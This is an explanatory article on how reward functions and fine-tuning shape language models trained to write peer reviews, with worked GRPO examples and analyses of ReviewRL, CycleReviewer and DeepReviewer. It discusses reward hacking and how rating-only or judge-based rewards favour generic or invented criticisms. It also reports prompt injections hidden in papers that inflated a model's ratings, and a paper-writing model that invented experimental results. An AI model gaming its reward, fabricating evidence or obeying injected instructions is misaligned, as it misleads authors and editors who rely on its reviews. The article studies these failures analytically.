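# Reward signals for training language models to write peer reviews

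## How a reward trains a model to write reviews

Automated peer review uses a language model, a program that generates text, to write the reports that journals and conferences ask of human experts. Interest has grown with the number of submissions. *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR handle thousands of papers and tens of thousands of reviews each year. General-purpose models can write reviews, but *REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) summarises earlier findings that these reviews overpraise the paper, stay generic and overlook details. Several groups have therefore trained models specifically for reviewing.

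In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce existing reviews. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reviews, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring reviews more likely. Most systems use fine-tuning to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. In their survey of the field, *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mainly teaches style and structure, while reinforcement learning can train for qualities such as insight and helpfulness. Whether it does depends on the reward, because a formula, a classifier or another language model has to score how insightful a review is, and a review may score highly for other reasons.

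### What a review contains, and what can be checked

A conference review usually has a summary, a list of strengths, a list of weaknesses, questions for the authors and an overall rating, often from 1 to 10. Reward designers have turned this layout into checks. *ProReviewer* (2026) checks for a summary, at least one strength, at least one weakness and an overall score. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires headed sections for summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and references.

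The example reviews come mostly from OpenReview, a website where several machine learning conferences run their reviewing and publish the results. Su and colleagues collected 184,857 pairs of reviews and author replies there, from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. REMOR draws on 16,800 reviews of 5,500 ICLR submissions. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, sampled about 1,000 ICLR submissions, preserving the mix of years, research areas and acceptance outcomes. Other sources are rarer. *REM-CTX* (2026), the successor to REMOR, uses 234 publications from the Transparent Peer Review initiative, the ACL Anthology and NeurIPS. In this literature, "human reviewers" therefore mostly means reviewers at a few machine learning conferences.

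A mathematics problem has an answer that a program can check, but a review has no such answer. Two competent reviewers may raise entirely different objections to one paper and both be right. They may also be doing different jobs, since reviewing covers whether the claims are sound, whether anyone will find them interesting and whether the text is clear. Ryu and colleagues point out that no collection of reviews, human or machine-written, lists every valid concern about a paper, so a criticism that matches none of the existing ones may still be correct. Even when the criticisms are fixed in advance, experts agree only moderately about their quality. Three experts scored the same 226 criticisms of seven papers, and their scores for whether each criticism rested on correct premises had an average Spearman correlation of 0.64. (Spearman correlation measures how well two lists agree on order,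 from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for the same order.)

The rating is easier to handle because a program can subtract one number from another. Zeng and colleagues call reviewing a non-verifiable problem with a "partially verifiable outcome", meaning the rating, and treat the average of the human reviewers' ratings as the truth, but that average can be unreliable. Su and colleagues left ratings out of their data because the scores on OpenReview are typically the final ones, given after the authors have replied. A reviewer persuaded by the reply may raise the rating without changing the original criticisms, so the two no longer match.

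Researchers usually report agreement on ratings in two ways. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between predicted and true ratings, so lower is better. Spearman correlation measures only how well the predicted order matches the true order. The two measures can disagree badly about which model is better. Suppose three papers have human ratings of 4, 5 and 6. A model that rates them 7, 8 and 9 has a perfect Spearman correlation and an MSE of 9, while a model that rates them 6, 5 and 4 reverses the order but has an MSE of 2.7. A milder disagreement occurs with real systems. On 472 ICLR 2025 papers, Zeng and colleagues measured an MSE of 3.45 and a correlation of 0.54 for DeepReviewer, an earlier fine-tuned model. Their own model, before any reinforcement learning, had a better MSE (2.83) but a worse correlation (0.34).

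MSE also has a weakness when human ratings cluster, as in the ReviewRL training data, where a large share of papers' average ratings fall between 5 and 6. A model can give every paper the overall average rating without reading any of them. Its MSE then equals the variance of the human ratings, which is small when they cluster.

### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. At each training step, it receives the text of a paper and writes several reviews. The reviews differ because the policy picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. REMOR writes four reviews per paper and ReviewRL writes eight. The reward function then scores every review.

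What drives learning is the advantage, which is how far a review's reward lies above or below the rewards of the reviews in the same comparison. The most common way to compute it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by using the group's own average. For a group of $G$ reviews with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of review $i$ is

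$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the rewards from their mean.

Take four reviews of one paper with rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.32.

| Review | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.26 |
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.63 |
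| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.63 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.26 |

Training now raises the probability of reviews 1 and 2 and lowers that of reviews 3 and 4. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so one review can have a positive advantage only if another has a negative one. Training therefore makes a poor review more likely if the others in its group are worse, and a good review less likely if the others are better.

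*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) stresses that GRPO in this form applies one advantage to the whole review, with no separate advantages for single tokens. If review 1 contains one sentence of sharp criticism and nine of padding, all ten sentences become more likely.

Two brakes limit the update. Leaving out the averaging over tokens, the quantity that training maximises is

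$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of the review under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Once that ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction given by the sign of the advantage, moving it further does not increase the objective, so a single group of reviews cannot change the model drastically. The last term penalises drift from a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04. The usual reason for such a penalty is that, without one,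 the policy ends up exploiting errors in a learned reward.

Reinforce++, the method behind ReviewRL, standardises advantages over the whole training batch, which covers many papers, whereas GRPO standardises them within one paper's group. GRPO can therefore give trivial differences in reward the same advantages as large ones. For example, rewards of 0.54, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.46 produce exactly the advantages in the table above. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives as one reason for its method that GRPO becomes unstable when all the rewards in a group are similar, because the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantage "explodes". The formula does not quite imply this, since with four reviews no advantage can exceed about 1.73, however small the standard deviation gets.

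For reviewing, the choice of algorithm seems to matter less than using a reward at all. When Zeng and colleagues trained one model with the same reward under three algorithms, the MSE of its ratings fell from 2.83 to 2.59 with Reinforce++, 2.63 with GRPO and 2.69 with PPO. They report this comparison only for ratings, so we can't tell whether the written criticisms differed.

### Two consequences of learning by comparison

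A reward component that is equal for all reviews in a comparison does not affect what the model learns. Suppose every reward has the form $r_i = u_i + c$, where $c$ is a bonus that each review in the group receives, perhaps for having all the required sections. The bonus also raises the mean by $c$, so $r_i - \text{mean}(r) = u_i - \text{mean}(u)$. The standard deviation does not change, so the advantages stay the same. For example, adding 1 to all four rewards in the table gives 1.9, 1.7, 1.3 and 1.1 but leaves the four advantages unchanged. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the KL penalty then acts on the model.

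A format reward has limited effect when the model already follows the format. The format score in Su and colleagues' system has a maximum of 1.5, and their starting model already averaged 1.49 in their tests. Training raised the average to 1.50. Such a reward can still correct the occasional review that lacks a heading, but in most groups every review gets the same format score, so the reward cancels out. Reinforce++ compares reviews across papers, so a component cancels completely only if it is equal across the whole batch.

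The same reasoning applies to components that vary only a little. When a designer adds two components and standardises the sum, the one with the wider spread dominates, as *Two is better than one* (2026) explains. Suppose one component gives four reviews the rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and a second gives them 0.46, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.54, which is the opposite ranking with a tenth of the spread. The sums are 1.36, 1.18, 0.82 and 0.64, and the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, the same as without the second component. Equal weights, which *REM-CTX* uses, therefore do not guarantee equal influence. *GDPO* (2026) proposes standardising each component separately before adding them.

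If a reward is computed from only one part of a review, reviews that agree on that part get the same reward. For example, a reward that depends only on the rating has the form $r = f(\text{rating})$, so any two reviews that rate the paper 4 both receive $f(4)$. Equal rewards within a group give equal advantages, so training strengthens both reviews by the same amount, even if one finds a fatal error in a proof and the other praises the formatting. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that two outputs with the same total reward get the same GRPO advantage, whatever mixture of components produced the total.

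A rating reward can indirectly favour careful analysis if the model writes its analysis before its rating, because careful analysis may lead to better ratings. It does so only to the extent that the analysis changes the rating. Zeng and colleagues got overly generic reviews when they rewarded rating consistency alone, which suggests that the indirect effect is weak.

### Three invented reviews

An invented example makes it possible to compare rewards on the same material. A paper has a mean human rating of 4. The venue rejected it, and other papers later cited it 30 times. A policy has written three reviews of it:

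| | Rating | What the review contains |
|---|---|---|
| Review A | 4 | Every required section, filled with generic remarks |
| Review B | 6 | One real flaw: the authors trained the baseline on less data |
| Review C | 5 | A long restatement of the paper |

A generic remark is one that would fit many papers, such as a request for more experiments. The baseline in Review B is the method the authors compare theirs with. If the baseline had less training data, the improvement they claim may come from the difference in data, and the authors or an editor could act on that. Most readers who wanted to know what is wrong with the paper would choose Review B.

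A deliberately simple reward for the three reviews is minus the distance between each review's rating and the human mean. Review A receives 0, Review B −2 and Review C −1. The mean reward is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so the advantages are +1.22, −1.22 and 0. Training therefore makes Review A, the generic one, more likely and Review B, which found the flaw, less likely. The reward is working as defined, because it measures closeness of ratings and Review A's rating is the closest.

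Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that does not serve the purpose the reward was meant to measure. A model can do this without intending to. Su and colleagues tried to prevent one case in advance. Their system searches the literature before it writes, and a reward for searching could produce a model that searches endlessly and never delivers a review, so they penalise both too few steps and too many. Hacking is harder to establish after the fact. Hu and colleagues trained a general chat model with GRPO and saw its reward and KL divergence climb quickly together, which they read as a sign of hacking. This is a warning sign at most, because the GRPO model scored 46.8 on a separate chat benchmark, while their own model, which had drifted far less, scored 46.7.

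A more direct test is to find the easiest change to a review that raises the reward, where an easy change is one that requires little reading of the paper and little skill the policy lacks. Easy changes matter most because GRPO can only strengthen what the policy already writes now and then. A different digit in the rating turns up in almost every group of samples, but a correct remark about unequal training data turns up rarely. If the remark raises the reward no more than the digit does, training won't favor it. Under the simple reward above, the easiest way to raise Review B's reward is to replace the 6 with a 4, and deleting the paragraph about the baseline would not lower that reward.

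## CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer: learning from example reviews without a reward

CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer learned to write reviews through supervised fine-tuning alone, without a reward. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained CycleReviewer with 12 passes over a collection of ICLR reviews. *DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) produced DeepReviewer by fine-tuning Phi-4, a general 14-billion-parameter model, on examples that other language models had largely rewritten from human reviews.

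CycleReviewer learned from example reviews, without a reward. It is easy to mistake for a reinforcement learning system because *CycleResearcher* calls it a "reward model". *CycleResearcher* uses reinforcement learning to train a separate model that writes papers, with CycleReviewer's average rating as the reward. Wu and colleagues list the whole project under reinforcement learning, and DeepReview under systems of cooperating agents.

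### What fine-tuning optimises

Let $x$ be a paper and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of an example review. Fine-tuning changes the model $\pi$ so as to lower the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next in the example. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.3 adds 1.20. The loss doesn't weight tokens by importance.

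Suppose an example review contains the flaw from Review B in the form "The authors trained the baseline on less data". The criticism depends on the word "less", since with "more" the comparison would be unfair to the authors' own method. If the model gives "less" a probability of 0.6, raising it to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.41. The model might give the second word, "authors", a probability of only 0.3, because the sentence could also have begun "The baseline". Raising that to 0.9 lowers the loss by 1.10. Predicting the reviewer's phrasing therefore lowers the loss more than twice as much as predicting which method was treated unfairly.

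Standard phrases become predictable early in training and then contribute little to the loss. The rest comes from words that are hard to predict. Some of these words express judgements, but others reflect a choice of synonym, the order of the points, or which of the paper's flaws the reviewer happened to mention.

The best possible result follows from a standard identity. Averaged over the reviews that humans might write about a paper, the loss equals

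$$H(p_{\text{human}}) + D_{KL}(p_{\text{human}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $H$, the entropy, measures how varied the human reviews are. The model cannot change $H$, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero, which means that the model writes like a randomly chosen reviewer of that paper. If half the reviewers would rate a paper 3 and half would rate it 8, a perfect imitator gives 3 half the time and 8 half the time. The simple distance reward from the previous section would push every rating towards 5.5.

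### CycleReviewer's simulated committee

The training data, Review-5k, covers 4,991 ICLR 2024 papers with over 16,000 reviewer comments. Weng and colleagues used 4,189 papers for training and 782 for testing. Each example has the usual written sections, an overall rating, and scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. The base model was Mistral-Large-2, with 123 billion parameters.

CycleReviewer writes a whole committee's reviews in one output, ordered from the lowest rating to the highest. Weng and colleagues chose this order to get a range of views. A simulated senior reviewer then sums up the reviews and recommends a decision. The final rating is the average of the simulated reviewers' ratings, which partly solves the problem of the 3s and 8s. The developers built this averaging into the procedure, so the model did not have to learn it.

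To compare the model with people, Weng and colleagues set aside one human reviewer's rating for each test paper and treated the average of the other reviewers' ratings as the truth. They then measured how far the human's rating and the model's rating were from that average. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of these differences.

| | MSE | MAE | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 2.34 | 1.16 | 75.4% |
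| CycleReviewer | 1.43 | 0.92 | 74.2% |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 3.02 | 1.34 | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.61 | 2.24 | 52.6% |

*CycleResearcher* reports a 26.89% reduction in MAE relative to individual reviewers, but these figures give about 21%.

Even so, the comparison favours the model. Suppose that each human rating is the paper's expected rating plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the paper has $n$ reviewers. The human's MSE is then $\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$, because both the human's rating and the average of the others are noisy. A model that always gives the expected rating has an MSE of $\frac{\sigma^2}{n-1}$, which is a quarter of the human's when there are four reviewers. A model that ignores the paper and always gives the overall average has an MSE of $v + \frac{\sigma^2}{n-1}$, where $v$ is the variance of expected ratings between papers. Even this model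 beats the single human if expected ratings vary less between papers than reviewers' ratings vary on the same paper ($v < \sigma^2$).

Reviewers disagree a lot. Slides from NeurIPS on its 2014 and 2021 experiments report little correlation between the average scores of independent committees. CycleReviewer's lower error therefore shows that its average is steadier than one person's rating, not that the model judges papers better than that person.

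The decision accuracy is better evidence, because the model nearly matches the human there without such help. The general-purpose models are a weak comparison, though. GPT-4o's macro F1, which weights accepted and rejected papers equally, was 34.5 out of 100, the same score a model with GPT-4o's accuracy would get by giving every paper the same decision. CycleReviewer scored 74.0, so it separates many accepted papers from rejected ones.

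### DeepReviewer's manufactured examples

Zhu and colleagues argue that public reviews mostly record conclusions, which leaves a model little to learn about how a reviewer reached them. They therefore built examples that include intermediate reasoning, starting from 18,976 ICLR submissions from 2024 and 2025. Two general models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, did most of the writing, in three stages:

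1. For novelty, Qwen writes three research questions about the paper, and Gemini analyses its motivation, ideas, methods and experiments. A search retrieves about 60 related papers, a ranking model keeps the ten most relevant, and a question-answering model writes a report from them.
2. For the reviewers' perspectives, Qwen takes each human review together with the authors' reply and turns the criticisms into concrete technical suggestions.
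3. For verification, Gemini looks for evidence in the paper for each comment and assigns a confidence level. Qwen then writes a new meta-review, the summary a senior reviewer would give, from the original one, the comments and the results of the checks.

Qwen finally checked every example for logical consistency and completeness, and the pipeline discarded those that failed. The resulting dataset, DeepReview-13K, has 13,378 examples.

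Choosing examples does part of the work of a reward. Fine-tuning on a filtered dataset maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $w_i$ is 1 for an example that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. Leaving aside the clipping and the KL penalty, a GRPO step changes the model in the same way, with the advantage $A_i$ in place of $w_i$.

However, a weight of 0 only removes the example from training, whereas a negative advantage would make the model less likely to produce it. The developers also set the weights before training, for texts that the model did not write, so the weights don't change if the model develops a fault of its own. But because this method uses no reward, the model cannot learn to hack one.

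The filter selects reviews for the properties it checks, such as completeness and consistency. Review A, one of the three invented reviews, would pass easily because it has every section and its generic remarks don't contradict anything. Review B might fail the consistency check because it reports a serious flaw but still rates the paper 6.

The rewriting has more influence than the filter because it changes what the examples contain. Qwen was instructed to keep the technical depth, make the feedback actionable and preserve a professional tone, qualities that another designer might have put into a reward. But the rewriting also draws on experimental results and proofs from the authors' replies, while DeepReviewer sees only the submission when it writes a review. Fine-tuning still makes the detailed suggestions more likely, so the model may learn to produce specific-sounding details it has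 no basis for.

### Ratings, decisions and a judge model

Zhu and colleagues tested DeepReviewer on 1,286 ICLR papers and compared it with smaller versions of CycleReviewer. The last row below follows from the acceptance rates of the two test sets, 43.7% and 31.1%.

| | MSE, 2024 | MSE, 2025 | Decision accuracy, 2024 | Decision accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer (14B) | 1.31 | 1.34 | 64.1% | 68.8% |
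| CycleReviewer (70B) | 2.49 | 2.43 | 63.0% | 67.8% |
| Rejecting every paper | – | – | 56.3% | 68.9% |

DeepReviewer's ratings are much closer to the human averages than CycleReviewer's, although Zeng and colleagues measured a much larger error on their own selection of papers. Its decisions are less impressive, and on the 2025 papers they were right no more often than those of a program that rejects everything. DeepReviewer does not simply reject everything, however, since its F1 score on those papers was 0.62. Constant rejection would score about 0.41 if Zhu and colleagues averaged over accepted and rejected papers as Weng and colleagues did.

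To assess the quality of the text, Zhu and colleagues had Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking compare pairs of reviews. On the 2024 papers, DeepReviewer won 88.2% of comparisons against OpenAI's o1, 80.2% against DeepSeek-R1 and 98.3% against CycleReviewer-70B. Its lead varied widely by criterion. Against o1, it won 89.8% of comparisons on constructive value but only 25.1% on technical accuracy, where it lost 11.7% and tied the rest. Against Gemini's own reviews, it won 59.4% overall but lost slightly more often than it won on technical accuracy (20.8% to 18.8%). The large margins are thus mostly in qualities that the rewriting had added to the examples.

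Gemini preferred DeepReviewer's reviews to its own, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of objectivity. This is weak evidence, because Gemini also wrote the paper analyses and evidence checks in the training examples, and a judge may well favour reasoning that resembles its own. Win rates also depend on the opponent. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports that its multi-agent system beat DeepReviewer-14B in 90.5% of overall judgements.

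### DeepReviewer 2.0

*DeepReviewer 2.0* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fine-tuned model with a fixed procedure around an unmodified model of 196 billion parameters. The model first lists the paper's claims, the evidence for them and the risks, using only the manuscript, and decides which points to verify. It then searches the literature and writes criticisms, each tied to a passage, with evidence and a follow-up action. The system releases the review only if it meets minimum requirements for traceability and coverage.

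This adds no reward, because the model's parameters never change. The release check resembles a format reward, but it can only block a finished draft, not train the model to produce fewer drafts that fail. In the published code for ResearAI's *DeepReviewer 2.0* (2026), the check's default minimums are ten annotations, three literature searches and three distinct queries. Ten trivial annotations would meet the first minimum, and the whole check is off unless a user enables it.

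On 134 ICLR 2025 submissions, the system covered 37.3% of major issues under a strict criterion, compared with 23.6% for Gemini-3.1-Pro-preview, and won 71.6% of blind comparisons with a human review committee. The comparison with Gemini changes both the model and the procedure, so it can't show how much the procedure contributed. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes the design as a move away from imitating reviewers and towards judgements whose evidence people can inspect.

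### Typical reviews and true criticisms

Imitation works best for what many examples share, such as the layout, the tone, the usual objections and a plausible range of ratings. It also reproduces incidental features of the training data. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of simulated reviewers from one to six, performance was uneven for numbers other than four. They suggest this is because the training examples cluster around four reviewers.

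Learning to give ratings near the training average can sometimes help. When Zhu and colleagues hid malicious instructions in papers to raise their ratings, Gemini's average rating rose from 4.23 to 8.49, while DeepReviewer's rose only from 5.38 to 5.69. They credit DeepReviewer's multi-stage reasoning, but imitation of the training reviews may be enough to explain the small change. The ratings in those reviews average 5.18, and a model that has learned to stay near that number will change its rating little in response to hidden instructions, or perhaps to an unusually good paper.

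The loss doesn't measure whether a criticism is true or a rating is deserved. In *CycleResearcher*, the paper-writing model invented all its experimental results, because running real experiments would have slowed training. When Weng and colleagues generated 100 papers and selected by CycleReviewer's scores, the average score reached 7.02, compared with 5.69 for papers that conferences had accepted. Three human experts, following ICLR's guidelines, gave papers selected in this way an average of 4.8, below the ICLR 2024 average of 5.5 for all submissions. The panel was small, but the gap is large. Selecting from 100 candidates favours papers whose faults CycleReviewer misses, and so does training a model on its ratings.

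*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) already uses DeepReviewer to score machine-written papers, and describes the system's judgements as grounded in explicit evidence from the manuscript. DeepReviewer writes out evidence for each weakness, and Gemini's checks gave the training data some information about which criticisms the papers support. But fine-tuning teaches the model to write text that looks like such a check, whether or not the evidence it cites supports the criticism. Fine-tuning also gives a mistake in an example as much weight as a correct remark. If a human reviewer had misread the paper and written that the baseline had "more data", fine-tuning would have made the model more likely to write "more".

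## ReviewRL: matching human ratings and beating a reference review

ReviewRL begins with imitation, as DeepReviewer did, then adds a reward. Half of the reward depends on how close the policy's rating is to the human average and on whether the output has the required parts. The other half comes from a judge, a second language model that compares the review with an existing review of the same paper.

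Before the policy writes anything, a separate model (Qwen3-8B) generates three questions about the paper's novelty, methods and relation to earlier work. A search agent searches arXiv for answers. The policy receives the paper and the search results, writes out its reasoning, then writes the review and a rating.

### The rating term

Let $s$ be the average human rating, converted to a scale of 1 to 10, and $\hat{s}$ the rating that the policy gives. The rating-match reward of Zeng and colleagues is

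$$R_{\text{rating}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is a Gaussian, or bell curve. It equals 1 when the two ratings agree and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. Zeng and colleagues do not state their value of $\sigma$, so the examples below use $\sigma = 1$.

*ProReviewer* instead reduces the reward linearly, by a ninth of a point for each point of distance. The two methods give very different rewards for large errors.

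| Distance from the human average | Gaussian, $\sigma = 1$ | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

Suppose the human average is 3. Lowering the policy's rating from 5 to 4 raises the Gaussian reward by 0.47, but lowering it from 8 to 7 raises the reward by only 0.0003. A linear reward rises by 0.11 in both cases. The Gaussian reward therefore gives the policy precise guidance when its ratings are already close to the human average but almost none when they are far off, which affects how training has to start.

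Neither formula contains the text of the review, so two reviews with the same rating get the same reward, whatever they argue.

### Missing parts and the clipped sum

The format reward is a penalty of one point for each required element that is missing. Zeng and colleagues require a marked block of reasoning, a summary, strengths and weaknesses. They combine the penalty with the rating term as

$$R_{\text{rule}} = \text{clip}\left(\alpha R_{\text{rating}} + \beta R_{\text{format}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

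where $R_{\text{format}}$ is minus the number of missing elements, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights whose values they do not state. Clipping replaces any sum below 0 with 0 and any sum above 1 with 1.

The lower limit has a side effect. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, again only for illustration, the clipped sum is:

| Distance from the human average | Nothing missing | One missing | Two missing | Three missing |
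|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the rating is exact, each missing part lowers the reward by 0.25. When the rating is two points off, the first missing part lowers the reward by 0.14 and any others have no effect, because the sum has already reached 0. At three points off, even the first has almost no effect. Similarly, a review with three missing parts earns no more reward when its rating is one point off than when it is three points off.

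This problem is probably rare in practice, because the policy has already learned the layout from examples and a judge may well reject a review that has no list of weaknesses. Still, the penalty is weakest for the reviews that most need correcting.

### The judge's verdict

The judge is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general model with twice as many parameters as the policy. It receives part of the paper, the policy's review and a reference review, and picks the better review. Its instructions list factual accuracy, completeness, level of detail, comparison with existing work, constructiveness and clarity as criteria. The judge reward $R_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if the judge picks the policy's review and 0 if it picks the reference.

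To earn the judge reward, the policy has to beat a reference review that is usually a machine-written summary of human opinions. For part of the data, a language model merged several human reviews into one formatted review. For the rest, Zeng and colleagues used the rewritten meta-reviews in DeepReview-13K, the dataset used to train DeepReviewer.

The judge's instructions forbid ties, so when two reviews are equally good, a trivial difference, perhaps even the order in which the judge reads them, can decide the whole judge reward. The verdict also doesn't measure how much better one review is, so a review that barely beats the reference gets the same 1 as one that finds a fatal error the reference missed.

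How much the judge can check depends on how much of the paper it is given, which the prompt describes only as "abstract/content". A judge given just the abstract could tell that a remark about unequal training data is specific, but not whether it is true. An invented flaw, stated confidently and with a plausible table number, might win as easily as a real one.

The full reward is

$$R = \gamma R_{\text{rule}} + (1-\gamma) R_{\text{judge}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

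The weights are equal, but the judge's verdict affects the ranking of reviews more than the rating does. A review that beats the reference gets at least 0.5 even if its rating is far off, and one that loses gets at most 0.5 even if its rating is exact, so a losing review can never score higher than a winning one. The rating decides the order only among reviews with the same verdict, where it matters a great deal.

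### The three invented reviews under this reward

The invented paper from the first section has an average human rating of 4. Review A is generic and rates it 4, Review B finds the real flaw in the baseline and rates it 6, and Review C restates the paper and rates it 5. Assume that all three have the required parts, that $\alpha = 1$, and that the judge prefers only Review B to the reference review.

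| | Rating term | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Review B | 0.14 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Review C | 0.61 | 0 | 0.30 |

The rating term alone ranks the generic Review A first and the useful Review B last. The judge moves Review B to first, but Review A stays close behind. If these three reviews formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be +0.38, +0.99 and −1.37, so training would make Review B more likely and, to a lesser extent, Review A too.

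Changing Review B's rating from 6 to 4 would still raise its reward by 0.43. Review A's reward can rise only if the judge comes to prefer it, and the reward does not depend on how that happens. The review could be revised to identify a real flaw, or to include enough detail and related work to look more thorough than a short digest. If that worked, Review A would receive the full 1.00 and Review B would again score far lower.

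The result therefore depends heavily on how a 14-billion-parameter judge model scores reviews. This reward would be sensible if the judge reliably recognised true and important criticisms, but if it rewarded specificity and coverage instead, training would select for those qualities and the rating term could not correct it.

### Training and the collapse to 6

Zeng and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the ICLR 2024 part of DeepReview-13K for two epochs. The reinforcement learning data covered 17,877 papers, about 97% of them from ICLR and NeurIPS. Training took 15 optimisation steps over 48 hours on 16 GPUs. If each step used one batch of 128, the policy trained on at most 1,920 papers, about a tenth of the collection.

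When Zeng and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the policy rated most papers about 6, whatever their quality. They blame the tendency of general models to overrate papers, which leaves these models with a weak reward signal.

The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an MSE of 12.02 on the test papers, so its typical error is about 3.5 points. With $\sigma = 1$, the Gaussian reward rises by only 0.04 when an error falls from 3.5 to 2.5 points, but by 0.56 when it falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Most of the reward therefore comes from improving ratings that are already close to the human ones. Many papers have average human ratings between 5 and 6, so a policy that starts out too generous can earn reward on them by settling at 6, without learning to tell papers apart.

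To make this less rewarding, Zeng and colleagues rebalanced the data by removing some papers with average ratings between 5 and 6 and repeating papers with more extreme averages. If six papers have averages of 3, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 9, a policy that rates everything 6 earns an average rating reward of 0.67. If the averages are 3, 3, 6, 6, 9 and 9 instead, the same policy earns 0.34, so it has more to gain from reading the papers.

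Rebalancing alone reduced the collapse but did not prevent it. Fine-tuning and rebalancing together produced ratings across the whole scale. The published distributions do not include a run with fine-tuning alone, so it is unclear whether a fine-tuned policy needs the rebalanced data.

Over the 15 steps, the average training reward rose within a range of roughly 0.35 to 0.50. The curve shows only the total reward, so a rise of 0.15 could mean that the policy beat the reference 30 percentage points more often, that its rule-based reward improved by 0.30, or some mixture of the two. Since the average stayed at about 0.50 or below, practically every review that beat its reference received an above-average reward, however bad its rating.

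The outputs also grew longer until about step 10 and then levelled off. Zeng and colleagues take this to mean that the policy learned to write in more detail. It may have, but the judge's instructions were to value completeness and detail, so the outputs could also have grown because the judge rewarded length itself.

### How much the ratings improved

Zeng and colleagues tested the model's ratings on 472 papers from ICLR 2025, a year they excluded from the reinforcement learning data. The last column gives the share of paper pairs that the model's ratings put in the same order as the average human ratings.

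| | MSE | Spearman | Pairwise direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 12.02 | 0.158 | 0.514 |
| CycleReviewer-8B | 4.41 | 0.482 | 0.495 |
| DeepReviewer-7B | 3.45 | 0.539 | 0.639 |
| ReviewRL before reinforcement learning | 2.83 | 0.335 | 0.528 |
| ReviewRL | 2.59 | 0.634 | 0.579 |

Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the Spearman correlation, but reduced the MSE by only 9%. The typical error fell from 1.68 to 1.61 points on the rating scale. The same recipe lowered the MSE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 3.01 to 2.80, so the small reduction in error also occurred with another model.

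Reinforcement learning improved the policy's ordering of papers much more than its placement of them on the rating scale, although the rating term rewards only placement. If a model's ratings have correlation $r$ with the human averages, the lowest MSE achievable by shifting and stretching those ratings is $V(1-r^2)$, where $V$ is the variance of the human averages. The formula needs ordinary correlation, but Zeng and colleagues report rank correlation, so their figures give only an estimate. Before reinforcement learning, the model had an MSE of 2.83 and a correlation of 0.335, which implies that $V$ is at most about 3.2. The trained model's correlation of 0.634 would then allow an MSE of 1.9 or lower, but its actual MSE is 2.59.

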